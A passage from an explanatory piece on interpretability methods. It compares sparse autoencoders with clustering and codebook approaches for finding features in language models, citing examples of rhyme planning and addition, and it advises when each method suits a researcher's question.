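The case for SAEs is stronger when a researcher wants to know how a model combines several pieces of information. Peng and colleagues describe work that used close relatives of SAEs to study a model writing rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit" were active at the same point, before the model began the line ending in "rabbit". When the model added 36 and 59, one feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50. Together, the two features give 95. A single cluster could represent such a combination only as a whole, without showing its two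 parts.

Clusters and codebooks suit a more limited question, such as which training examples a classifier treats like a given input. They need only the task's own text, and they give a reader one set of examples. An automatic judge recognised K-Means clusters 97% of the time and SAE features 79% of the time, though the examples favoured the clusters. A very small SAE can serve the same purpose if a task has only a few broad categories, as in the study of reasoning sentences. For a survey of general text on a small budget, Exemplar Partitioning is worth trying before a large SAE, unless the researcher needs to separate features that always occur with stronger ones.
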